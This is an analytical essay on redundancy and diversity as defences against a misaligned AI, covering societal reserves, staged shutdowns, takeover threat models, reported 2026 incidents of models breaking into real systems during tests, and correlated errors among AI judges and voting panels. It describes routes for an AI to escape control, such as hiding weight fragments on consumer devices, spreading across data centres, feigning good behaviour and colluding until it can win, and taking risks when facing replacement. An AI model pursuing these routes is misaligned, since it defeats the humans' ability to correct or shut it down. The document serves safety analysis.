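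A defence against sabotage can make spying easier. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied an electric motor whose controller receives sensor readings through three encrypted channels and follows the majority. An attacker has to forge messages on two channels to make the motor do something dangerous, but can learn what the machine is doing by reading any one of them.

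Suppose each encryption product has an independent 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that the attacker knows about:

| Encryption on the three channels | Attacker can read the data | Attacker can control the motor |
|---|---|---|
| The same product on all three | 10% | 10% |
| Three different products | 27% | 3% |

Using three products makes sabotage less than a third as likely but makes spying almost three times as likely. Gashi and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is generally worthwhile for highly critical uses of this controller, where sabotage could cause an accident. A company that mainly wants to protect a trade secret might prefer to use just one product.

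Giving each channel its own encryption key avoids this conflict. If all three channels share a key, an attacker who tries possible keys one by one will find it, on average, halfway through the list, and can then both read the data and control the motor. If the keys are different, reading one channel takes just as much work, but controlling the motor takes twice as much because it requires a second key. Different keys do little good, however, if a flaw in the encryption lets the attacker find any key easily.

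A spare can also avoid much of the conflict by doing less than the component it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a backup doesn't need all the main system's functions, and may have only enough to "get you home in an emergency". A news site, for instance, could keep a plain copy of its public pages on a server that doesn't run PHP. The copy would hold no passwords or customer records, so an attacker who broke into it would find no secrets. In October 2026, it would have let the owner switch off the main site while readers could still see the public pages.

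## Whether society's spare capacity would hold against a misaligned AI

Societies keep spare capacity, such as food stocks, hospital generators and power stations that can cover one another's outages. People live in so many places that no disaster in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could test these reserves in ways that storms and saboteurs have not. Some researchers think the reserves would make a takeover much harder, while others think a sufficiently capable AI would find a way around them.

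### Making a shutdown bearable

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what governments could do if AI systems were operating outside anyone's control. Such systems would still need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, and Gruetzemacher proposes cutting these off in stages. The mildest measures affect a single data centre at most. The next stage disconnects networks and shuts down computing clusters. In the last stage, governments switch off power and industrial production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

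Leaders might put off such a decision until it was too late. Reserves of food, medicine and power would make the decision easier, because fewer people would die in a shutdown. Suppose a month-long shutdown would kill 50 million people but prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill a billion. If we count only deaths, the shutdown is worth ordering when the chance of the catastrophe is above 5%. If reserves cut deaths from the shutdown to one million, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

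Leaders could then act earlier and on weaker evidence, but they would also act on more false alarms. An adversary might stage an alarm to make a country shut down its own systems. Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong evidence before anyone orders the widest shutdown, and concedes that it may not arrive quickly.

Food may be the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their findings.

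Reserves might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because they make the outcome harder to predict. How well this works depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it can keep a position worth 60 by behaving well, it gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 60%. Reserves that lowered the chance from 90% to 40% would deter it. But if its developers are about to replace it, so that behaving well is worth only 5, the threshold falls to 5% and the same reserves would not deter it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems facing replacement may take significant risks.

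### Eight billion people as spares

Humanity resembles a k-out-of-n system with an enormous surplus, because a few thousand survivors out of eight billion could eventually revive the species. In 2025, three RAND Corporation researchers examined whether an AI could overcome that surplus, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any AI to wipe out.

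Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to wipe out humanity. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could approach total lethality, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

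Dispersal gives no protection against the team's third danger, a hotter planet. Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would be enough to make it uninhabitable. Engineers would call this a common-mode failure, because everyone depends on the same atmosphere.

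The findings therefore support the hypothesis only in part. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people.

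The AI needs all four, so it is now in the weak position of a series system. If each had an independent 50% chance of being present, the AI would have all four only 1 time in 16. But three of the four are capabilities that probably improve together, so the chance of having all four could be well above the product of the individual chances.

Extinction is also a very demanding threshold for harm. Vermeer's team did not count the collapse of civilisation, and a few thousand survivors in remote valleys could not take back control from an AI. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in lasting control would have no reason to hurry. It could make some people kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext. Isolation would protect people much less from such an AI than from an epidemic, because the AI could search for them for as long as it needed to.

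### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published a scenario called "AI 2027". In one version, nearly everyone dies. In mid-2030, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the AI astonishing new technology while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He listed defences against airborne disease that people could adopt now or soon. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid tests for infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5).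 In a population without immunity, each measles patient is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number to one or fewer, too low for an outbreak to grow.

The multiplication assumes that the disease doesn't evade any of the three defences. An attacker would look for a disease that does. If the infection escaped the tests, the reduction would be only sixfold, and a disease as contagious as measles would still spread from each patient to two or three others. To counter this, Buterin proposes installing sensors that read the genetic sequence of any virus in the environment, including unknown ones. They might also detect several pathogens that become dangerous only in combination.

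Buterin thinks such defences could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking, by creating a high chance that the attack would partly fail. He doesn't expect them to give humanity an easy victory, and thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous.

The argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. It must also be unable to control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. Each condition rules out a single cause that would disable all the defences at once.

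Buterin is unusually optimistic about the second condition. At first, an attacker with the only powerful bug-finding AI would discover many flaws. Once such tools were widely available, developers could use them to remove flaws before releasing their software. This could protect the systems on which lives depend, though not all software, because people would keep writing more of it. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one AI developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

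In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo agrees that prepared defenders could foil any particular plan, but fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leading AI would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant, thinks six months may not matter much because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

They also disagreed about whether people would notice if an AI left out the defences that could stop it. Davidson suggested asking the AI and human experts separately for their 50 best ideas, so that an obvious omission would raise suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that people would not agree on what an omission meant, and that an AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered.

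In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defence keeps pace, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One example doesn't show that defenders are always late, but Berlin's grid operator was late too. It knew about its cable bridge and had not moved the last cables in time. Buterin shows that a set of defences is conceivable, but not that every city would have them.

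### Routes the defenders did not list

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think preparation of this kind would fail. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their book's main claim as being that, by default, anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such an AI didn't care about us and used the world's resources for its own ends, we would tend to die as a side effect.

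The book's chapter on a conflict between humans and AI is called "We'd Lose". Abram Demski similarly argues against Buterin in the LessWrong discussion that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any we could think of, so we learn little from examining biological weapons, hacking and persuasion in turn. Someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can likewise expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

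An informed attacker picks the available method most likely to work. Greater ability gives it more methods to choose from, which can raise its chance of success but can't lower it. Defences tested against every method on a list may therefore still fail against one that isn't on it.

This shows that greater ability improves the odds of winning, but not by how much. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. A much better player can still lose if they start with too few pieces, and an AI that began with no factories, land or army would start at a large disadvantage.

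Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can change. For example, people could keep the ability to disconnect power stations by hand, using equipment that software cannot override. Engineers could then cut the power without having foreseen how an AI would misuse it. The AI could still try to persuade or bribe the person at the switch, but this is less reliable than exploiting a flaw that works every time, and it may expose the plan.

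Holden Karnofsky's 2022 blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues that an AI would not have to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. It considers systems only about as capable as people, and assumes that training the first one takes 10³⁰ calculations and running it takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, a workforce equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

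According to Karnofsky, copies of a misaligned AI might mostly behave well while companies gave them more work and influence. Like people planning a revolution, they would avoid attacks that were bound to fail and wait until they could win together. Spreading AI among many companies and governments wouldn't prevent this if the systems were willing to cooperate against humans.

### What changes when the attacker is an AI

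An AI attacker could differ from recent human saboteurs and hackers by running many copies of itself at once, searching for flaws with little effort, waiting for years, and starting from inside systems it already helps to run.

If defeating one component costs c, defeating N components that each need separate work costs N × c. Suppose a team of hackers needs 100 days per component, and a service has ten different ones:

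| Attacker | Work to defeat one component | Work to defeat all ten | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human team | 100 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| Ten AI copies, each as fast as the team | 100 days | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| Ten AI copies, each 100 times as fast | 1 day | 10 days | 1 day |

Diversity multiplies the attacker's work by ten in every row. But against the fastest attacker, the defender would need 1,000 different components to bring the work back to 1,000 days, and nobody can buy 1,000 different operating systems. The last column matters as much as the amount of work, because operators can't recover between simultaneous attacks.

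Unlike saboteurs, an AI that attacked through computers would not need people at every site. It would still need people or robots to burn a cable bridge, so c falls much less for physical sabotage than for hacking. Components that an attacker can disable only on site therefore keep more of their value.

Patience is less of an advantage than it seems, unless the attacker can quickly replace the footholds it loses. An attacker who must hold ten secret footholds until the day of the attack is relying on a series system, since losing any one is enough to stop the attack, and updates or suspicious engineers will close some of them. Suppose each foothold lasts 300 days on average and the footholds close independently. If finding a replacement takes 100 days, each one is open 75% of the time (300 out of every 400 days), and all ten are open together only 6% of the time. If finding a replacement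 takes one day, all ten are open together 97% of the time, and defenders would have to close each foothold after three days on average to get that back down to 6%.

More preparation also gives defenders more chances to discover the attack. Diversity helps by forcing the attacker to break in, say, ten times instead of once. If each break-in has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, defenders have a 40% chance of discovering at least one. An AI careful enough to reduce the risk to 0.5% per break-in would be discovered only 5% of the time.

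Inside access can remove most of the work of an attack. If a utility lets an AI manage its network, the AI already has passwords and knows the layout, and its unusual commands may look like routine maintenance, so c may be close to zero for the components it runs.

### What the AI would depend on

AIs also have weak points. Karnofsky accepts that if people realised what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need sites safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent servers for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work.

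Ordinary engineering practice could make a misaligned AI harder to shut down. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software engineers consider a single point of failure a serious design flaw. They also plan how to keep a service running when someone deliberately cuts the power to some of its machines.

The people trying to regain control would then be attacking a redundant system. Suppose they have an independent 95% chance of shutting down each data centre in time. If the AI runs in one data centre, they succeed 95% of the time. If it runs in ten and can carry on from any of them, they succeed only about 60% of the time. This is a reason to act during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short time after an AI has escaped but before it has built up redundant infrastructure.

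Even a successful shutdown might not be final. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI hides pieces of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on consumer devices. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the model when restrictions end. Suppose there are 100 pieces with 1,000 copies of each, and a clean-up has an independent 99% chance of wiping each device. The chance that at least one copy of every piece survives would still be more than 99%. The rebuilt system might run very slowly, but it would have information about how the first attempt failed.

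The AI's need for maintenance is harder to overcome. If a tenth of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still work after ten years. Power stations need fuel and repairs much sooner than that. An AI that killed the people who do this work before it could replace them would lose the power and repairs it depends on. This is why Vermeer's team made independence from humans one of its four requirements. In "AI 2027", Consensus-1 avoids this problem by covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks.

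AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts, and companies are working to reduce it. A country that automated its power stations, chip factories and repair crews would end that dependence, even if no AI had planned it.

### The hacking evidence from 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software. That June, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model had made flaws much easier to find in practice.

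The difference matters because c includes both finding a flaw and turning it into an attack. Suppose the first takes 60 hours and the second takes 40. If AI makes only the second task ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 64, but if it makes both ten times faster, the total falls to 10. Epoch AI's review is good evidence that AI reduces the work an attack takes, but it doesn't establish the larger fall. The PHP flaws that researchers discovered with AI later in the year suggest that finding flaws is getting easier too.

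Anthropic's restricted release gave some defenders a head start, as Buterin would want, but it lasted only two months. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months may be enough to patch a browser, but many industrial control systems go far longer between updates.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models during tests.

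Two barriers failed in Anthropic's cases. The configuration error removed the isolation, and the models' own caution did not make up for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the models' behaviour as misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The malicious package shows that attackers don't always have to defeat components one by one, since a single package can reach every program that includes it.

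These cases bear only on the early stages of controlling important systems, one of the four things Vermeer's team thought an AI would need. The models were carrying out hacking tasks that people had set them, so the break-ins are not evidence that they were seeking power. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but a takeover would probably require a lot of it. Breaking into a company's computers is also much easier than keeping control of hundreds of systems while their owners try to remove the intruder. The cases also did not test whether an AI could keep power stations and chip factories running without people.

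They do weaken the reassuring assumption that an AI would have to form a hostile plan before it attacked anything real, since recklessness and a configuration error were enough to cause an attack.

### Keeping services running and keeping control

Spare capacity is most useful when an AI causes damage without trying to stay in charge. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent accidents of this kind as companies add AI agents to complicated systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. Some might cost billions of dollars but fall far short of a national catastrophe. A backup generator or a second supplier helps in these accidents as it would in other failures. Jackson argues that countries that recover well could gain more from AI in the long run than those that develop it first.

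Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. If trading programs or other AI agents set off a runaway reaction, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. The reaction then stops, and operators can soon start again. But an AI resisting control may adapt to each measure, so restrictions have to stay in place until people have good reason to think the threat is gone. A reserve that lasts a week may therefore be enough for an accident but much too small for a conflict.

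People could lose control of AI without any service being interrupted. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs do their jobs well until they are ready to act. Gruetzemacher describes a slower process in which organisations come to depend on AI over many years, people lose the skills to do without it, and oversight weakens. A power grid could meet the N-1 criterion throughout while an AI decided who received the electricity, and its spare lines would go unused because nothing had failed.

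The spare capacity that matters for keeping control is a second way to give orders, such as the manual switching that ended Ukraine's 2015 blackout. This backup remains usable only as long as people practise using it.

Some spare capacity can make a misaligned AI harder to control. Extra power lines and generating capacity that keep a city supplied may also keep a data centre running during an attempt to shut it down. A hospital generator or a local food stockpile is much less of a problem because it can keep people alive but can't run a large data centre. If a government wants to be able to switch off an AI's power, small local reserves are a safer investment than a grid that nobody can turn off.

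The same conflict arises in one of Gruetzemacher's proposals, under which robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from a system under human control. Suppose three centres can issue it. An AI has an independent 10% chance of capturing each centre, and an accident has an independent 10% chance of silencing it:

| Centres that must approve | AI can authorise the robots | Accident stops the robots |
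|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

An operator who cares only about keeping the service running would accept approval from any one centre. Gruetzemacher wants safety mechanisms to disconnect the AI if the mechanisms are compromised, which favours requiring more approvals, even though this causes more stoppages. Those stoppages are reasonable for warehouse robots, but if robots deliver medicine or repair power lines, people would need another way to do that work during a stoppage.

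## When the backups are themselves AI systems

Requiring two of three centres to approve the robots works only if an attacker has to capture each centre separately. If all three leave the decision to copies of one AI model, an attacker may be able to capture them all through a single flaw in that model.

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. One model may grade another's answers, several may vote on a decision, or one may serve as another's backup. These models count as separate components only to the extent that they fail at different times.

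Suppose five AI systems vote on whether to approve payments, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong together is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.0012

or about 0.12%. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and four of the five systems add nothing. Even a small overlap does a lot of damage. If all five err together on 1% of payments and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 1.06% of the time, nine times as often as with full independence.

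### Copies of one model

Voting among five copies of one model is close to the case where all the voters err together. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently, but they have the same weights and therefore mostly miss the same things. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models imitated individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of those voters. Running a model five times did not measurably reduce its errors for the groups it represented worst.

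Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as deciding whether a computer program was correct. In their theory, each voter's judgement has a part that all the voters share and a part of its own. Adding voters averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. However many voters there are, the majority is still wrong with probability

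Φ(−z/√ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the voters' judgements, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is set so that Φ(−z) is one voter's error rate. For a voter that is wrong 5% of the time, z is 1.645.

Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives an error rate of 1.7% with unlimited voters, which is worse than the rate for five independent voters. At a correlation of 1, it gives 5%.

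Copies of a model still protect against a broken server or a power cut. They can also make different mistakes if they receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to classify speakers at council meetings, varying the examples and context it received. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single version.

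deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running critical decisions past several AI systems that vote under Byzantine rules, so that four systems can tolerate one that lies. This fails if the four are copies and the lie comes from a hidden flaw or goal in their weights, because all four then have it. Suppose a newly trained model has a 5% chance of containing such a goal. Four copies all have it 5% of the time. Four models with independent 5% chances include two or more bad ones, enough to defeat the vote, only 1.4% of the time.

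deVadoss and Artzt recognise that identical copies could all fail in the same way, and they ask for different designs, training data and suppliers. In one of their examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth thinks it is a person, and the car drives on. That is the right decision only if the four have not made the same mistake.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

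*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Twenty models that rated how well CVs matched job descriptions also tended to misjudge the same CV and job pairings.

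In the dataset with 349 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they were about 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more likely if they shared a basic architecture. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. These figures don't show how often both models got a question wrong. Some wrong answers are also tempting to almost anyone, which would raise agreement even between unrelated models.

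Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another problem. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), so simple agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

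The similarity measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the questions were multiple-choice, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Llama 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, probably because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

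Newer models still share many mistakes. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models on classifying 483 passages about finance. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from rival companies, were equally accurate and made 35 errors each. If their errors had been independent, we would expect them to share two or three, but they shared 27. Some of this overlap may be due to ambiguous passages.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. They counted a panel of n judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another.

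| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one.

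Models with highly correlated errors don't necessarily fail together often. Hossain and colleagues' figures imply that two of the leading models from different companies were both wrong on about 5% of items, and two of the small models on about 16%. The small models made far more errors, though these were less correlated. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones made the panel more diverse and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the second. But the more diverse panel was not always more accurate. GPT, Claude and Grok voting by themselves reached 93.3% on the first test, though only 68.0% on the second.

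In some studies, some strong models fail in different ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) adapted Knight and Leveson's experiment to programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. The stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, though most of the 12 were older or smaller than the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' tests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 questions were almost uncorrelated, while a group of other models made very similar errors.

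Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting among five versions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all five versions came from the same model, that proportion was only 24%.

### When more voters help the attacker

An attacker can look for the questions on which models tend to fail together. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as more models vote, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each model is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the error rate approaches zero, even if the models' errors are correlated.

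Suppose each voter is wrong 60% of the time on a hard 2% of questions and just under 4% of the time on the rest, which is again 5% overall. On any given question, the voters err independently:

| Voters | Majority wrong on a random question | Majority wrong on a hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 68% |
| 101 | 2.0% | 98% |

Going from one voter to five makes accidents much rarer but slightly improves the chances of an attacker who knows a hard question. With 101 voters, this attacker almost always succeeds. In a test on random questions, the panel of 101 would still be more than twice as reliable as one model.

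### Why models share mistakes

Models from different companies share much of their history. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists three causes: developers train on overlapping public text, build on the same base models or on one another's, and test against the same benchmarks. If a false claim is common on the web, several companies may train their models on it without any contact with one another.

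A model can also learn another's habits by training on its output. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out tasks. On one measure, the similarity between the two models' use of software tools rose from 0.59 to 0.72. *Model Maps* (2026) describes further links, such as using one model to label another's training data or to grade its answers. An error in the grading model can affect every model that developers select or improve with its help.

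A shared supplier can also make backups fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and reached 29 of them through one service, OpenRouter. A company that used those 29 models through OpenRouter as backups for one another would lose access to all of them if the service went down.

*Three Ceilings* (2026) suggests that mistakes may become more alike as models improve because progress removes a model's individual errors faster than the ones it shares with other models. Suppose two models each make ten errors in 100 answers, four of them shared. If better training leaves each with three shared errors and one of its own, the shared portion rises from 40% to 75%. There are fewer shared errors than before, but the second model now catches only one of the first model's four errors, instead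 of six of its ten.

### Shared mistakes and deliberate cooperation

In all these studies, models answered separately and researchers counted their errors. Two models can make the same mistake unintentionally and without communicating, just as Knight and Leveson's students did when they forgot the same angle. The studies did not measure a different danger, that AI systems might deliberately cooperate against the people relying on them.

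A low error correlation between two AI systems is weak evidence that they would not cooperate. They might or might not share a goal, regardless of whether they fail on the same mathematics questions. In Karnofsky's scenario, misaligned AIs do their jobs well until they can win, so tests of their work would show few errors.

Copies of one model protect poorly against both random failure and an intelligent adversary, since they share whatever mistakes and goals their weights contain. Using models from different developers should help if one company's training went wrong or a saboteur tampered with it. It would help less if the training methods common to all the companies tend to produce similar goals.

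### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers also stack alignment techniques, which are methods of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They hope to achieve defence in depth, where the system stays safe even if some of the techniques fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

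Dung and Mai then examine seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from, respectively, human raters, another AI and a weaker supervisor. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal activity linked to traits such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers use the combined results to train a stronger AI.

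For each technique, they ask whether seven conditions could make it fail:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | 2 | 1 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| The AI starts pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems cooperate against their overseers | 3 | 1 |
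| Training on a narrow bad task makes the AI misbehave widely | 4 | 0 |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | 4 | 0 |
| The AI behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations | 6 | 0 |

The three feedback techniques share five of the seven conditions, so combining them may add little protection. They are also the cheapest and easiest to use with current methods. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because only the last of the seven conditions could make both fail. However, Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

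The analysis is presented as exploratory and rests on argument rather than experiments. Its table and text disagree in places. For example, the table shows no problems with pretence or cooperation between AIs for iterated amplification, but the text lists both as risks. The analysis leaves out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail for other reasons.

Goel and colleagues mention a case in which two safeguards were less separate than they seemed. Researchers had proposed adding "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two were functionally similar.

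### What partly independent layers are worth

Two techniques that share a failure condition don't always fail together. Dung and Mai count something as a failure condition if it gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which could be far below 100%.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI starts pretending to be aligned early in training. If it does, each of three techniques has an independent 50% chance of failing. If it doesn't, all three work. Each technique then fails 10% of the time overall, and all three fail together 2.5% of the time. That is 25 times the 0.1% we would get if the failures were independent, but still only a quarter of the risk of relying on one technique. If the AI is pretending, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%, compared with 50% for one.

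*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that act on their own, makes a similar argument for layering safeguards, because each covers some gaps in the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) accepts that layers help less when their failures are correlated, so it proposes dividing safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations.

The correlation also affects which layer to add. Suppose the existing layer fails 10% of the time. A second layer that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. One that fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 2% risk, although it fails four times as often by itself. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques of the second kind.

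### Choosing backups that differ

Buying models from different companies is the simplest way to seek diversity, but it does not reliably provide it. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the main judge than one from the same family. Pairing a model that often withheld a verdict with one that usually gave one did help.

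Owners can instead measure how much their models differ. Tieman and Markou did this by compressing models' answers to open-ended questions, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the pairs of models that differed most had about half as much correlated failure on ten separate tests as the pairs that differed least. These results come from ordinary questions, so they can't rule out a rare flaw that an attacker might find.

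How the system combines the answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Their majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a system that acted only when all 15 agreed would act on a wrong answer for at most 1.6% of the questions. It would also stop often, so it suits only decisions that can wait.

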